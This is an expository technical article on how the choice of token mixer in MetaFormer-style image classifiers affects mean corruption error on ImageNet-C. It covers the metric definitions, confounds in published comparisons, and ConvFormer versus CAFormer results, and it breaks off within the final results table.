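# How much the token mixer changes corruption error in MetaFormer vision models

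## What are a token mixer and a corruption error?

An image classifier assigns each picture to one category from a fixed list. Researchers usually train and compare classifiers on ImageNet-1K, a set of photographs in 1,000 categories with about 1.3 million images for training and 50,000 for validation. The standard score is top-1 accuracy, the share of validation images for which the classifier's top prediction matches the label. The better neural networks of the early 2020s score roughly 80% to 86% when trained on this set alone. Noise, blur, fog or heavy compression in the images lowers the accuracy of all of them, but by different amounts.

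Many of these networks cut the image into a grid, turn each cell into a vector of numbers (a *token*) and pass the grid through a long series of similar blocks. In each block, one part, the *token mixer*, moves information between positions, and another part works on each token by itself. The mixer can be self-attention (the operation that defines a Transformer), convolution or a plain average over neighbours. Damage at one position spreads to other positions, or cancels out against them, mainly in the mixer, so the choice of mixer may affect how well a network handles corrupted images. Measuring that effect requires changing the mixer while keeping the rest of the network and its training the same, which few experiments do.

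### The MetaFormer block

The shared plan got its name from Yu, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MetaFormer Is Actually What You Need for Vision*. A MetaFormer is a Transformer with the attention module left blank. Any operation that passes information between tokens may fill the gap. The image enters as a matrix $X$ with $N$ rows, one per token, and $C$ columns, one per channel (a channel is one of the numbers in a token's vector). Each block then computes

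$$Y = \mathrm{TokenMixer}(\mathrm{Norm}(X)) + X$$

$$Z = \sigma(\mathrm{Norm}(Y)\,W_1)\,W_2 + Y$$

In the first line, Norm rescales the features to a steady range and the mixer combines information from different rows. The "$+\,X$" is a residual connection, which adds the block's input back, so the mixer only has to supply a correction to that input.

The second line is the channel MLP. The matrix $W_1$ expands each token from $C$ numbers to $rC$, the nonlinear function $\sigma$ transforms the result (for example, by setting negative values to zero), and $W_2$ reduces the token back to $C$ numbers. Both matrices multiply from the right, so they act on each row separately and move no information between positions. The first line mixes positions, but some mixers, such as attention, also mix channels.

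PoolFormer, which Yu and colleagues built to test the idea, has four stages, each a run of blocks at one grid size. For an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the grid shrinks from 56 by 56 tokens (3,136) in the first stage to 7 by 7 (49) in the last. In the smaller versions, each token grows from 64 channels to 512 over the same stages. Small convolutions between stages shrink the grid and also combine neighbouring positions, so a network of this shape passes some information between tokens whatever its mixer does.

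PoolFormer was designed to test the hypothesis that the block as a whole matters more to performance than the mixer inside it. It uses about the weakest mixer available, pooling, which averages each token with its neighbours and has no learned parameters. A PoolFormer with 56 million parameters reached 82.1% accuracy on ImageNet-1K. DeiT-B, a well-tuned vision Transformer with 86 million parameters, reached 81.8%, and ResMLP-B24, which mixes tokens with learned linear layers, reached 81.0% with 116 million. The paper cautions that this result does not make the token mixer "insignificant" and only means that the mixer need not be attention.

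This is good evidence that a crude mixer can be enough for clean photographs, but weaker evidence about what a mixer contributes, because PoolFormer and DeiT differ in other ways too. DeiT keeps one grid size throughout, while PoolFormer uses four and has a modified normalisation layer. The tests covered clean classification, object detection and segmentation, and the hypothesis could hold for all three but fail for corrupted images.

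### ImageNet-C

The standard test for corrupted images comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation images and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, which fall into four groups:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse noise
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur
- weather: snow, frost, fog and changed brightness
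- digital: changed contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

Each corruption comes at five levels of severity, from barely visible to extreme. That makes 75 corrupted versions of the validation set, or 3.75 million test images. Most of the corruptions imitate problems that occur in real cameras or files. For example, Gaussian noise appears in low light, and bit errors can cause impulse noise. The test images are saved as lightly compressed JPEGs, so an image with added noise also has slight compression damage.

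The test measures average performance under damage that does not target the classifier. It differs from work on adversarial examples, where an attacker searches for the small change most likely to fool a particular network.

The dataset comes with a rule that networks should train on ordinary images and see the 15 corruptions only at test time. Training may include cropping, mirroring and even other distortions, such as uniform noise. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the test corruptions and ask anyone who does so to state it clearly. They worry that a network trained on these corruptions would look more robust than it is, and they point to earlier work in which fine-tuning on one type of blur did not carry over to other blurs. They supply speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation as four extra corruptions for researchers to tune against.

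### Corruption error, mCE and relative mCE

A network's raw result on ImageNet-C is a list of 75 error rates. Write $E_{s,c}^{f}$ for the top-1 error of network $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$. Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide by the errors of AlexNet, a convolution network from 2012, and obtain the corruption error:

$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{E_{1,c}^{f} + E_{2,c}^{f} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{f}}{E_{1,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + E_{2,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} + \dots + E_{5,c}^{\text{AlexNet}}}$$

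The mean corruption error, or mCE, is the average of the 15 corruption errors, in percent. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100 by definition. ResNet-50, a convolutional network commonly used as a reference, scores 76.7.

A network can earn a low mCE just by being accurate in general. The relative corruption error therefore counts only the mistakes that the corruption adds:

$$\mathrm{Relative\ CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{f} - E_{\text{clean}}^{f}\right)}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} \left(E_{s,c}^{\text{AlexNet}} - E_{\text{clean}}^{\text{AlexNet}}\right)}$$

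The relative mCE is the average over the 15 corruptions. The original paper prints this formula without the inner brackets, so it is unclear whether the clean error is subtracted once or at every severity. The published results show that it is subtracted at every severity. Under Gaussian noise, ResNet-50 has a corruption error of 80 and AlexNet has an average error of 88.6%, so ResNet-50 gets about 70.9% of the images wrong. That is 47.0 points above its clean error of 23.9%. AlexNet's error rises by 45.1 points from its clean error of 43.5%. Dividing 47.0 by 45.1 gives 1.04, or 104%, which matches the results table. Subtracting the clean error only once would give about 83%.

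ConvNeXt-T, the smallest of a family of convolution networks from *A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022), has a clean error of 17.9%. *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* (2024) reports its errors on single corruptions, and four of them are enough to show how to calculate both measures.

| Corruption | AlexNet error (%) | ConvNeXt-T error (%) | CE (%) | Relative CE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
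| Gaussian noise | 88.6 | 37.1 | 41.9 | 42.6 |
| Glass blur | 82.6 | 63.0 | 76.3 | 115.3 |
| Brightness | 56.5 | 23.3 | 41.2 | 41.5 |
| JPEG compression | 60.7 | 32.6 | 53.7 | 85.5 |
| Mean of the four | 72.1 | 39.0 | 53.3 | 71.2 |

In the glass blur row, whether ConvNeXt-T is more robust than AlexNet depends on the measure. ConvNeXt-T makes fewer mistakes than AlexNet on the blurred images, so its corruption error is below 100. But its accuracy falls 45.1 points from clean images, while AlexNet's falls only 39.1, so ConvNeXt-T's relative corruption error is above 100.

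Dividing by AlexNet's error also gives the corruptions different weights. One extra point of plain error adds 1.8 points to the corruption error for brightness, where AlexNet did fairly well, but only 1.1 points for impulse noise, where AlexNet got 92.3% of the images wrong. A mixer that mainly reduced errors on noise would therefore improve mCE less than one that reduced errors on brightness changes by the same number of points.

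Hendrycks and Dietterich used the two measures together to compare architectures. From AlexNet to ResNet-50, the mCE fell from 100 to 76.7 but the relative mCE rose from 100 to 105.0, which suggests that most of the improvement on corrupted images came from better accuracy on images in general. Architecture could still affect corruption error separately from clean error. DenseNet-121, in which layers reuse the outputs of many earlier layers, had a slightly higher clean error than ResNet-50 (25.6% against 23.9%) but a lower mCE (73.4) and a much lower relative mCE (92.8).

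### What a point of mCE is worth

AlexNet's error, averaged over the 15 corruptions, is 78.9%, so multiplying an mCE by 0.79 gives a fair estimate of the plain error rate on ImageNet-C. The estimate is not exact, because an average of ratios is not the ratio of the averages, but it is close. ConvNeXt-T has an mCE of 53.2 and a plain error of 41.6%, a ratio of 0.78. Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, report accuracy and mCE for eight different networks, and the ratio is between 0.78 and 0.80 for every one. A network whose mCE is 4 points higher therefore makes about three more top-1 errors per hundred corrupted images.

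The conversion matters because papers report different measures. *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* (Yu, Si and colleagues, 2022) lists ConvNeXt-T at 53.2 on ImageNet-C, while *Can CNNs Be More Robust Than Transformers?* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2022) lists the same network on the same benchmark at 41.6. Both numbers are correct, but the second is the plain error, not divided by AlexNet's. *Wavelet Convolutions for Large Receptive Fields* lists both figures in adjacent columns, which confirms this. Swin-T, a Transformer of similar size, is likewise listed at 62.0 in one paper and 48.4 in the other.

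Papers use the label mCE for different measures. *PushPull-Net* (2024) uses it for the plain average error. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Visual State Space Models* (2024) uses it for errors divided by those of ResNet-50, which puts ConvNeXt-T at 67.55. *CEB Improves Model Robustness* (2020) defines both the plain average and the AlexNet-normalized version, which is the safest practice. It also notes that groups have used slightly different pipelines for the ImageNet-C task, so small differences between papers may not be meaningful even when the formula is the same.

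The robustness table in *MetaFormer Baselines for Vision* seems to contain one such mix-up. It lists an mCE of 34.9 for Robust-ResNet, a convolution network without any attention, almost 8 points better than the next best score in its size group, 42.6. Robust-ResNet comes from Wang and colleagues, who report plain error on ImageNet-C. The last row of their table of larger models matches the MetaFormer entry on every shared column: 17.3 billion operations, 81.6% clean accuracy, 51.1% and 38.1% on two other robustness tests, and 34.9 on ImageNet-C. Converted from plain error, 34.9 becomes an mCE of about 44, which is slightly worse than 42.6. The ConvNeXt-T and Swin-T rows in the MetaFormer table agree with the normalised values in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, so the mistake seems confined to the Robust-ResNet row.

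### Why comparing published models could not isolate the mixer

The obvious way to study token mixers is to test pretrained networks on ImageNet-C. Two groups did this with MLP-Mixer in 2021 and reached different conclusions. MLP-Mixer mixes tokens with learned linear layers across positions, without convolution or attention.

Benz and colleagues found the MLP-Mixer more robust than convolutional networks of equal accuracy. Their Mixer-B/16 and ResNet-50 have almost the same accuracy on clean images, 76.47% and 76.13%, but the Mixer's mCE is 67.35 and ResNet-50's is 76.70. The Mixer's plain error on corrupted images is 7.8 points lower. *Exploring Corruption Robustness* (Morrison, Gilby and colleagues, 2021) compared twenty pretrained networks and reported that MLP-Mixers "perform similarly to the CNNs". Mixer-B and ResNet-50 both scored 65.54, while nearly all the vision Transformers did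 much better.

Part of the disagreement is about measurement. Morrison and colleagues calculate mCE without AlexNet and only at severities 2 and 5. Their formula subtracts one error from the other and they describe it as a sum, but the values fit an average of the two. More important, their Mixer-B has a clean accuracy of 72.53%, about four points below the figure in the other paper. Their ViT-B, a standard vision Transformer, is nearly six points below the other paper's ViT-B, although the two ResNet-50 results agree to about a tenth of a point. The architecture can't explain the Mixer-B and ViT-B gaps, but different weights or image preparation could.

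The Mixer's error is 3.5 points higher than ResNet-50's on clean images but the same on corrupted ones, because corruption raises the Mixer's error by 38.1 points and ResNet-50's by 41.6. The two studies therefore agree on the direction of the difference in relative robustness, though its size varies greatly between them, and they conflict only on the absolute score.

Even full agreement would have been weak evidence about the mixer's effect, because the networks came from different laboratories, with different training data and training recipes (the optimiser, schedule, augmentation and regularisation), and do not share a block. Benz and colleagues admit that with public models it is "nearly impossible to rule out all other factors". Their own results show that those factors can have a larger effect than the Mixer's lead of 9 points. A second ResNet-50, first trained on a huge collection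 of hashtagged images, has an mCE of 60.49, which is 16 points better than that of the ordinary ResNet-50 with the same architecture.

The training recipe can change corruption error nearly as much. Wang and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet-1K with the recipe designed for DeiT and measured a plain error of 51.2% on ImageNet-C, compared with 60.8% for the ordinary ResNet-50 in the other study. Some of that 9.6-point difference may come from how the two groups ran the test, but it is larger than the 7.8 points that separated Mixer-B/16 from ResNet-50, so training could account for the Mixer's whole advantage.

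*Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?* (2021) tried to remove this confound by training ResNet-50 with several of the techniques used for Transformers. DeiT-S, a Transformer of about the same size, still did 4.3 points better on ImageNet-C than the best ResNet-50, and the paper concluded that training recipes were not the main reason for the difference. This is a better test than comparing downloaded models, but it still compares two whole architectures, and a ResNet block differs from a Transformer block in much more than its mixer.

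Yutong Bai and Cihang Xie, who worked on that paper, then helped write the reply to it. In the reply, Wang and colleagues object that the Transformer block is "already a compound design", so its advantage cannot be credited to attention alone. They trained every model with the DeiT recipe, and DeiT-S started with a plain error 8.4 points lower than ResNet-50's. They then changed how the convolution network divides the image, the size of its kernels and the number of its normalisation and activation layers. Four versions without any attention ended between 40.9% and 42.3%, against 42.8% for DeiT-S. Of those changes, only the kernel size concerns the token mixer. The lead that seemed to come from attention was therefore closed largely by changing parts of the network that a comparison of mixers should hold fixed.

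## What exactly is swapped, and what else changes with it?

*MetaFormer Baselines for Vision*, by Yu and colleagues, comes closer to holding those other parts fixed. It builds five kinds of network from the same block, each with a different token mixer: IdentityFormer, RandFormer, PoolFormerV2, ConvFormer and CAFormer. Some of these networks also differ in depth, normalisation, classifier or optimiser, so a gap in scores is better evidence about the mixer for some pairs of networks than for others.

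### The five mixers

IdentityFormer leaves the mixer out. The function in its place returns its input unchanged:

$$\mathrm{Identity}(X) = X$$

The identity mixer has no parameters and requires no computation. With it, the first line of the block becomes $Y = \mathrm{Norm}(X) + X$, which rescales the features without combining neighbouring positions.

RandFormer mixes tokens with a matrix of random weights that training never changes:

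$$\mathrm{RandomMixing}(X) = W_R X, \qquad (W_R)_{ij} = \frac{e^{U_{ij}}}{\sum_{k=1}^{N} e^{U_{ik}}}$$

Each $U_{ij}$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The fraction is a softmax, which makes the weights in every row positive and gives them a sum of 1. (Yu and colleagues print the product as $XW_R$, but the shapes don't fit that way round, and their code multiplies from the left.)

Despite its name, this mixer makes each output token close to a plain average of the whole grid, with modest random differences in how much each position counts. The numerator $e^{U_{ij}}$ always lies between 1 and 2.72 and averages 1.72, so with many tokens every weight falls between about $0.58/N$ and $1.58/N$.

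The matrix has $N^2$ entries for $N$ tokens. A block in the third stage, with 196 tokens, needs 38,416 frozen weights, but a block in the first stage, with 3,136 tokens, would need 9.8 million. Yu and colleagues therefore use random mixing only in the last two stages.

PoolFormerV2 keeps the pooling mixer of the original PoolFormer. Write $X_{i,j}$ for the token in row $i$ and column $j$ of the grid. With a 3 by 3 window, the mixer computes

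$$\mathrm{Pooling}(X)_{i,j} = \frac{1}{9}\sum_{p=-1}^{1}\sum_{q=-1}^{1} X_{i+p,\,j+q} \;-\; X_{i,j}$$

In both the formula and the PoolFormer code, the pooling mixer averages the features and then subtracts its input. Yu and colleagues added the subtraction because the residual connection already adds the input back. The token gets a weight of $-8/9$ and each of its eight neighbours gets $1/9$, so the mixer outputs zero wherever the features are uniform. The subtraction doesn't cancel the residual exactly, because the mixer subtracts the normalised input and the residual connection adds the original one.

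ConvFormer uses an inverted separable convolution, a design from the compact network MobileNetV2:

$$\mathrm{Convolution}(X) = \mathrm{PW}_2\big(\mathrm{DW}(\sigma(\mathrm{PW}_1(X)))\big)$$

This is itself a small network. The first pointwise layer, $\mathrm{PW}_1$, expands each token separately from $C$ channels to $2C$. An activation function $\sigma$ follows. The depthwise convolution, $\mathrm{DW}$, then slides a separate 7 by 7 filter over the grid for each channel, and $\mathrm{PW}_2$ reduces each token back to $C$ channels.

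The two pointwise layers have $2C^2$ weights each, and the depthwise filters have $49 \times 2C = 98C$ in total. At $C = 320$, only about 7% of the mixer's weights connect different positions. The other 93% mix channels within a token, as the channel MLP also does.

CAFormer replaces some of these convolutions with ordinary self-attention:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(X) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d}}\right) V\,W_O, \qquad Q = XW_Q,\; K = XW_K,\; V = XW_V$$

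The learned matrices $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ turn each token into a query, a key and a value. The mixer compares every query with every key, turns the similarities into weights with a softmax, and replaces each token with the weighted average of all the values. Here $d$ is the length of a key, and $W_O$ is a final linear layer. In practice, several smaller copies, called heads, run in parallel on different channels. Attention computes new mixing weights for each image, whereas a convolution applies the same filter to every image.

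| Mixer | Learned weights per block | Multiplications per token | Reach within one block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | 0 | 0 | the token itself |
| Random mixing | 0 (plus $N^2$ frozen) | $NC$ | whole grid |
| Pooling | 0 | almost none | 3 by 3 |
| Separable convolution | $4C^2 + 98C$ | $4C^2 + 98C$ | 7 by 7 |
| Self-attention | $4C^2$ | $4C^2 + 2NC$ | whole grid |

The channel MLP has $8C^2$ weights, so replacing pooling with convolution or attention makes a block about 50% larger. Any gain over pooling could therefore come partly from the extra weights.

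Convolution and attention are much closer to each other in size and computation. In the last stage, where $N = 49$, the attention term $2NC$ equals $98C$, so the two mixers need the same number of multiplications. In the third stage, attention needs somewhat more. By the formulas, CAFormer-S18 should have about 0.4 million fewer parameters than ConvFormer-S18 and need about 0.17 billion more multiplications. This fits the model list in the released code, sail-sg's *metaformer*, which gives 27 million parameters and 3.9 billion multiplications for ConvFormer-S18, and 26 million and 4.1 billion for CAFormer-S18. These differences are small enough that size is not a serious confound for this pair, the smallest of the models.

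### Which mixer sits in which stage

All five networks have the same four stages and grid sizes as PoolFormer.

| Network | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Stage 3 | Stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityFormer | identity | identity | identity | identity |
| RandFormer | identity | identity | random | random |
| PoolFormerV2 | pooling | pooling | pooling | pooling |
| ConvFormer | convolution | convolution | convolution | convolution |
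| CAFormer | convolution | convolution | attention | attention |

The first two stages don't use attention because the computation it needs per token grows with the number of tokens. In the first stage of the S18 models, attention would need about 18 times as many multiplications as the convolution mixer.

The depths and widths follow two separate plans, one for the three simple mixers and one for ConvFormer and CAFormer.

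| Networks | Size | Channels in stages 1–4 | Blocks in stages 1–4 | Parameters (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IdentityFormer, RandFormer, PoolFormerV2 | S12 | 64, 128, 320, 512 | 2, 2, 6, 2 | 11.9 |
| | S24 | 64, 128, 320, 512 | 4, 4, 12, 4 | 21.3 |
| | S36 | 64, 128, 320, 512 | 6, 6, 18, 6 | 30.8 |
| | M36 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 6, 6, 18, 6 | 56.1 |
| | M48 | 96, 192, 384, 768 | 8, 8, 24, 8 | 73.3 |
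| ConvFormer / CAFormer | S18 | 64, 128, 320, 512 | 3, 3, 9, 3 | 27 / 26 |
| | S36 | 64, 128, 320, 512 | 3, 12, 18, 3 | 40 / 39 |
| | M36 | 96, 192, 384, 576 | 3, 12, 18, 3 | 57 / 56 |
| | B36 | 128, 256, 512, 768 | 3, 12, 18, 3 | 100 / 99 |

RandFormer also has between 0.2 and 0.9 million frozen weights. PoolFormerV2-S36 and ConvFormer-S36 share a size label and have the same widths and number of blocks (36), but they distribute the blocks differently, and ConvFormer-S36 has about 9 million more parameters. Comparing them therefore doesn't isolate the effect of swapping pooling for convolution.

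The shared block's activation function, StarReLU, sets negative values to zero, squares the rest, and then applies a learned scale and shift. The block also uses ResScale, which multiplies the residual input, the "$+\,X$" in the block, by a learned factor for each channel. Yu and colleagues use ResScale only in the last two stages, which are also the stages where ConvFormer and CAFormer differ.

The two mixers may not benefit equally from these shared components. When Yu and colleagues replaced ResScale with LayerScale, which scales the mixer's output instead of the residual input, CAFormer-S18's lead in clean accuracy shrank from 0.6 points to 0.2. A swap therefore measures a mixer's effect inside one particular block, and that effect could differ in another block.

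### How closely ConvFormer and CAFormer match

At each size, the two networks have the same depths, widths, channel MLPs, normalisation and type of classifier. Yu and colleagues trained both for 300 epochs (passes through the training set) on the same images, with the same batch size and data augmentation.

The swap replaces the mixer in only 12 of the 18 blocks in the S18 model and 21 of the 36 blocks in the larger ones. The first two stages use convolution in both networks, and the study includes no all-attention model of this shape. The comparison can therefore show the effect of using attention after convolutional early stages, but not how using attention from the first stage would affect corruption error.

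The swap also changes several properties of the mixer. Convolution combines a window of 7 by 7 tokens with fixed weights, while attention combines the whole grid with weights that depend on the image. The convolution mixer also contains a StarReLU, which the attention mixer lacks. Attention's own nonlinearity, the softmax, acts on the mixing weights rather than the features. Channel mixing is a smaller concern because attention also mixes channels, through $W_V$ and $W_O$.

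If CAFormer does better on corrupted images, the comparison alone doesn't show which of these properties is responsible. Testing it with attention restricted to a 7 by 7 window would help separate the effect of reach from the effect of image-dependent weights. Yu and colleagues restricted CAFormer's attention to a sliding window for object detection, where they ran out of memory, but they report no such variant in their robustness tests.

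The training recipes also differ. These are the settings that do not match for training on ImageNet-1K, with values for S18, S36, M36 and B36 in that order where they depend on size:

| Setting | ConvFormer | CAFormer |
|---|---|---|
| Optimiser | AdamW | LAMB |
| Peak learning rate | 0.004 | 0.008 |
| Stochastic depth | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 | 0.15, 0.3, 0.4, 0.6 |
| Dropout in the classifier | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5 |

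AdamW and LAMB are rules for updating a network's weights during training. Stochastic depth skips blocks at random, with a probability that rises to the listed rate in the last block, and dropout sets random features to zero. Both are forms of regularisation, meant to stop a network from fitting its training images too closely. The S18 pair differs slightly in stochastic depth, and the three larger pairs differ considerably in dropout.

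There is a reasonable case for using different optimisers. With AdamW, CAFormer did slightly worse at the standard batch size of 4,096 than at 1,024, so Yu and colleagues switched it to LAMB, which suits large batches. Using AdamW for both models would have put CAFormer at a disadvantage, which would have partly accounted for any difference between them. But they report no ConvFormer trained with LAMB, so these results don't show whether it would have improved too. Because the training recipe can strongly affect corruption error, this is probably the most important gap in the comparison.

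Yu and colleagues also pre-trained the networks on ImageNet-21K, a collection of about 14 million images, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K. In that setting, ConvFormer-M36 and CAFormer-M36 are more closely matched than the other pairs. They have the same stochastic depth and classifier dropout in both phases, and of the listed settings, only the optimiser and its learning rate differ. If the M36 pair has about the same gap in corruption error as the others, mismatched regularisation is unlikely to be the main cause of the gap.

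Yu and colleagues report one score per model, without a range over repeated training runs. Two runs of the same network from different random starting weights rarely get the same score, so a small gap at a single size could be chance. Chance would be much less likely to explain a gap in the same direction at all four sizes and again after pre-training.

### A second pair with the same partial swap

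*Activation-Free Backbones for Image Recognition* (Wang, Gregory and Chrysos, 2026) introduces another pair of networks built on the same plan, CPolyNeXt and APolyNeXt. Both follow the four-stage MetaFormer layout but replace activation functions with products of features. CPolyNeXt uses convolution in all four stages, while APolyNeXt uses convolution in the first two and attention in the last two. The small versions both have 26 million parameters, and CPolyNeXt needs 4.8 billion operations while APolyNeXt needs 5.3 billion.

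The mixers differ from those in ConvFormer and CAFormer. CPolyNeXt runs two depthwise convolutions in parallel, one with a 3 by 3 filter and the other with a 5 by 5 filter that is usually dilated to cover a 9 by 9 area. The mixer reverses the channel order of one result and multiplies the two element by element, and this product replaces the activation. Another 3 by 3 convolution and a pointwise layer follow.

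APolyNeXt's attention replaces the exponential in the softmax with a fourth power:

$$A_{ij} = \left(s\, q_i \cdot k_j + 1\right)^4, \qquad \hat{A}_{ij} = \frac{A_{ij}}{\sum_k A_{ik}}$$

Here $q_i$ and $k_j$ are the query and key of two tokens, and $s$ is a learned scale. An even power can't be negative, so after the division the mixer still takes a weighted average, as in ordinary attention. This mixer also applies depthwise convolutions to the queries, keys and values, so the swap from CPolyNeXt to APolyNeXt keeps some local convolution in every block. That makes it a weaker test of replacing convolution with attention than the swap from ConvFormer to CAFormer.

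PolyNeXt is useful evidence mainly because it is a separate implementation with a different recipe. The paper describes one training configuration for the whole family, with a batch size of 1,024. Training CAFormer with AdamW caused no problems at that batch size. If both variants used the same optimiser, the pair avoids the biggest flaw in the earlier comparison.

Comparisons across the two studies would be much less reliable. CPolyNeXt and ConvFormer are both convolutional, but PolyNeXt has a different channel MLP, and each group of its blocks takes input from the two preceding groups instead of one. Wang and colleagues also used stronger regularisation. Any of these changes could cause a difference in corruption error between CPolyNeXt and ConvFormer.

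### How closely the simple mixers match

The comparison between IdentityFormer and PoolFormerV2 is better controlled than the one between ConvFormer and CAFormer. Only the mixer differs, and it differs in every block. At each of the five sizes, the two models have the same depths, widths, classifier and listed training settings, including the optimiser. They also have the same number of parameters, because neither mixer has learned weights.

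RandFormer and IdentityFormer are nearly as well matched. They differ only in the mixers of the last two stages and, at the largest size, in stochastic depth (0.3 against 0.4). Comparing RandFormer with PoolFormerV2 is harder because RandFormer has no mixer in the first two stages. PoolFormerV2's higher clean accuracy could come from pooling in the early stages, pooling instead of random mixing in the later ones, or both.

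The paper's robustness table covers ConvFormer and CAFormer but omits these well-matched networks, which use the three simple mixers. The most closely controlled swaps in the study therefore have published accuracies on clean images but no published corruption errors.

The networks with simple mixers differ from ConvFormer and CAFormer in many ways besides the choice of mixer. Their depths differ, and the convolution and attention mixers add millions of learned weights. ConvFormer and CAFormer end in a small MLP, which accounts for roughly 3 million of ConvFormer-S18's parameters, while the simple networks end in a single linear layer. The learning rate takes 20 epochs to reach its peak for ConvFormer and CAFormer, compared with 5 for the simple networks.

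The normalisation also differs, which is clear only from the released code. ConvFormer and CAFormer use ordinary Layer Normalization, which calculates a separate mean and variance for each token. IdentityFormer, RandFormer and PoolFormerV2 use a modified version that calculates a single mean and variance across all tokens and channels of an image. In the original PoolFormer-S12, replacing the modified version with the ordinary one lowered clean accuracy by 0.7 points.

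The PoolFormer paper contains the cleanest swap between pooling and convolution. Yu and colleagues replaced the pooling in PoolFormer-S12 with identity, with a random matrix in all four stages, or with a depthwise convolution. The convolution has no pointwise layers or activation around it, and the model's parameter count still rounds to 11.9 million. The normalisation and training recipe stayed the same. Clean accuracy ranged from 74.3% to 78.1% across these swaps, but the paper reports no ImageNet-C results.

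The same experiments include hybrids with attention in the last one or two stages, but these are not controlled comparisons. Yu and colleagues reduced the hybrids' batch size from 4,096 to 1,024, lowered the learning rate to match and returned to ordinary Layer Normalization, because the models did much better that way. The released code also gives the hybrids a learned vector for each grid position, which the pure pooling model lacks. Using attention in two stages increases the parameter count from 11.9 to 16.5 million. The two-stage hybrid's higher accuracy is the result of all these changes together.

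### How much mixing happens without a mixer

Even in IdentityFormer, the four convolutions that shrink the grid mix neighbouring positions. Their filter widths and step sizes determine how far the mixing reaches. The first, called the stem, has a 7 by 7 filter that moves 4 pixels at a time. The other three have 3 by 3 filters that move 2 grid positions at a time.

The size of the image patch that can influence a token through these filters is its receptive field. If layer $l$ has a filter of width $k_l$, and neighbouring positions in its input are $j_{l-1}$ pixels apart, the width of the receptive field grows as

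$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\, j_{l-1}$$

| Layer | Filter width | Spacing of its input (pixels) | Receptive field (pixels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stem | 7 | 1 | 1 + 6 × 1 = 7 |
| Before stage 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 + 2 × 4 = 15 |
| Before stage 3 | 3 | 8 | 15 + 2 × 8 = 31 |
| Before stage 4 | 3 | 16 | 31 + 2 × 16 = 63 |

A token in IdentityFormer's last stage can therefore combine information from a patch of 63 by 63 pixels, about 8% of a 224 by 224 image. Neighbouring tokens are 32 pixels apart, so their patches overlap by about half. The classifier then averages all 49 tokens. Before this step, the network has no direct way to relate distant parts of an object.

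The modified normalisation also passes information between positions. Its mean and variance depend on every token in the image, so a change in one corner slightly rescales the features everywhere else. This means "no mixing" is not strictly true, even outside the 63-pixel patch. Two numbers per normalisation layer carry very little information about where anything is, but they could respond to the many corruptions that affect the whole image.

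An experiment by Yu and colleagues suggests that mixing outside the blocks matters a lot. Their IdentityFormer with one grid size throughout, like DeiT-S, reached 68.2% clean accuracy. Replacing its stem with stacked overlapping convolutions raised that to 75.4%. The new stem also added about a million parameters and some computation, so its wider receptive field may not explain all of the 7.2-point gain, but they consider the wider field an important factor. Comparing IdentityFormer with another network therefore measures what a mixer adds to these convolutions, which is less than the full value of mixing.

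The same formula also applies to ConvFormer and CAFormer. In the S18 models, the three 7 by 7 mixers of the first stage widen the receptive field from 7 to 79 pixels. The next shrinking layer brings it to 87, and the three mixers of the second stage bring it to 231. That is wider than the image, before the two networks reach the stages where their mixers differ. A token near the centre can already draw on practically every pixel, although distant pixels may have little influence on it. The swap is therefore not between a purely local network and a global one. In the last two stages, CAFormer's attention connects distant tokens directly within a single block, with a strength that depends on the image.

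## How much does corruption error fall when attention replaces convolution in the last two stages?

CAFormer has a lower mCE than ConvFormer in all 16 pairs that Yu and colleagues tested on ImageNet-C. The corruption gap (ConvFormer's mCE minus CAFormer's) ranges from 2.4 to 6.7 points and averages 4.1. By the rough conversion to plain error, CAFormer makes about three fewer mistakes per hundred corrupted images on average.

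Most other evidence compares whole architectures. *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions* (2023) describes several studies that credit attention with better robustness and one that found vision Transformers about as robust as ResNets. It concludes that the contribution of the self-attention layer needs more investigation. On their own, the ConvFormer and CAFormer pairs seem to answer part of that question fairly clearly. But the gap in corruption error is smaller in a second family of networks, from 2026, and disappears in that family's largest pair.

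### The 16 pairs

The pairs cover four model sizes, two training sets and two image sizes. Yu and colleagues trained half of the networks only on ImageNet-1K, for 300 epochs at 224 by 224 pixels, then fine-tuned a copy of each for 30 epochs at 384 by 384. They trained the other half on ImageNet-21K for 90 epochs at 224 by 224, then fine-tuned them on ImageNet-1K for 30 epochs at one of the two image sizes.

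| Training data | Size | ConvFormer, 224 px | CAFormer, 224 px | Gap | ConvFormer, 384 px | CAFormer, 384 px | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1K | S18 | 51.7 | 47.4 | 4.3 | 51.0 | 46.1 | 4.9 |
| | S36 | 47.1 | 44.7 | 2.4 | 47.7 | 42.7 | 5.0 |
| | M36 | 46.5 | 42.6 | 3.9 | 48.4 | 41.7 | 6.7 |
| | B36 | 46.3 | 42.6 | 3.7 | 48.1 | 42.8 | 5.3 |
| | Mean | 47.9 | 44.3 | 3.6 | 48.8 | 43.3 | 5.5 |
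| ImageNet-21K, then 1K | S18 | 47.5 | 44.8 | 2.7 | 47.2 | 43.3 | 3.9 |
| | S36 | 41.0 | 38.5 | 2.5 | 41.3 | 36.8 | 4.5 |
| | M36 | 38.4 | 35.2 | 3.2 | 39.0 | 33.9 | 5.1 |
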